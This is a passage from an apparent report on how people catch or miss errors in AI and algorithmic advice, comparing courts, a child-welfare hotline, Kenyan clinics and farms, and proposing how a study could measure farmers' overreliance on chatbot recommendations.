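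In court, unlike in most workplaces, other people have a reason to look for errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff spotted fabricated quotations in a government lawyer's filing, and the judge confirmed that he was right. As the opponent, he had an incentive to look up the quotations, whatever produced them. This protection can fail, as it did when the trial court relied on false citations in its own order.

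### Miscalculated scores at a child-welfare hotline

The clearest case of staff resisting a system's mistakes comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives them a risk score calculated from government records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

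These errors were accidental and affected real decisions, so the study avoids the main weaknesses of planted errors. The workers had also heard the caller's account, which the software did not use. If the caller described a serious danger but the score was low, the worker already had a reason to doubt it.

The workers may not have noticed the fault. They may have disagreed with some scores because they gave more weight to the call. A score can also lead to a right or wrong decision whether or not it was calculated correctly. The study therefore shows that workers did not simply defer to the software, but not how many children they protected by overriding it.

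### What helps people catch errors

The settings differ in how easily people can check advice, how soon they learn about mistakes and who suffers from them.

| Setting | Independent information | Time | Feedback | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan clinics | The patient, test results and guidelines | A median of 11 minutes per visit | Patients may recover despite a mistake, or go elsewhere | Mainly the patient |
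| Courts | The text of the cited decisions | Often hours or days | An opponent or judge may expose the mistake | The client, and the lawyer if the court imposes a penalty |
| Child-welfare hotline | The caller's account and the family's records | Short if a child may be in danger | Often none if nobody investigates | Mainly the child and family |
| Farms | Product labels, dealers, advisers and the field itself | Depends on the crop, weather and pest | A dead crop is obvious, but a small loss in yield is hard to trace | Mainly the farmer |

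Independent information seems to help most when people come across it in their normal work and it bears directly on the mistake. The hotline workers heard the caller whether or not they doubted the score. The lawyer in *Farris* would have had to open each decision and look for the quotation. A clinician sees the patient anyway, but the examination may not reveal that the AI has recommended the wrong medicine.

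The evidence that liability reduces overreliance is weaker. Some lawyers still file false citations despite the risk of fines and damage to their careers. The threat of a penalty may deter many others, but the database cannot show how many. Wu stood to lose his whole crop and still followed the chatbot's advice because he did not suspect it was wrong.

Feedback from a colleague may be more useful than waiting to see the consequences of a decision. Penda's clinicians could not have learned from patients' recoveries which alerts they should have followed, but coaches could show them examples. Penda improved the software at the same time, so the coaching may explain only part of the change.

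These comparisons are rough, because the settings also differ in the kind of advice, the people and the quality of the AI. Still, they suggest that a farmer is in some ways worse placed than a lawyer to catch errors. He can check a herbicide label, but no opponent looks for mistakes in his spraying plan before he carries it out.

### Missing records from farms

No farming study comparable to the Kenyan review seems to exist. The farm trials in England recorded changes to fertilizer plans, and the study in Ghana recorded officers' edits to pesticide advice, but neither measured how often farmers followed wrong advice. A chatbot company has the farmer's question and the answer it gave, but the farmer may be the only one who knows what he sprayed, and the effect on the crop may be recorded elsewhere or not at all.

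To measure overreliance, researchers would need to link four things for each decision:

- what the farmer planned to do before seeing the advice
- the advice itself, including anything a filter removed or changed
- what the farmer did, with the product, dose, field and date
- an expert's judgment of the advice, made without knowing whether the farmer followed it or how the crop turned out

The first item matters because of what happened in Kenya. Without it, there is no way to tell a farmer whom the chatbot persuaded to use the wrong herbicide from one who was going to use it anyway. The last item matters because harvests depend partly on luck, so a good or bad harvest doesn't reliably show whether the recommendation was good.

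Such a study would have to be large. The 115 harmful responses in Kenya were enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 58% to within about nine percentage points. If 2% of a farming app's recommendations were wrong, experts would have to review about 5,750 recommendations to find 115 errors. Researchers could reduce the work by reviewing more of the riskiest advice, such as herbicide recommendations, if they adjusted for this when calculating overall rates.

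Developers could also run a filter silently at first, as Penda did with its software. For several months, they could record which recommendations the filter would have blocked and what farmers did with them. They could then switch the filter on for a random half of users and compare how often each half followed the errors that the filter missed.
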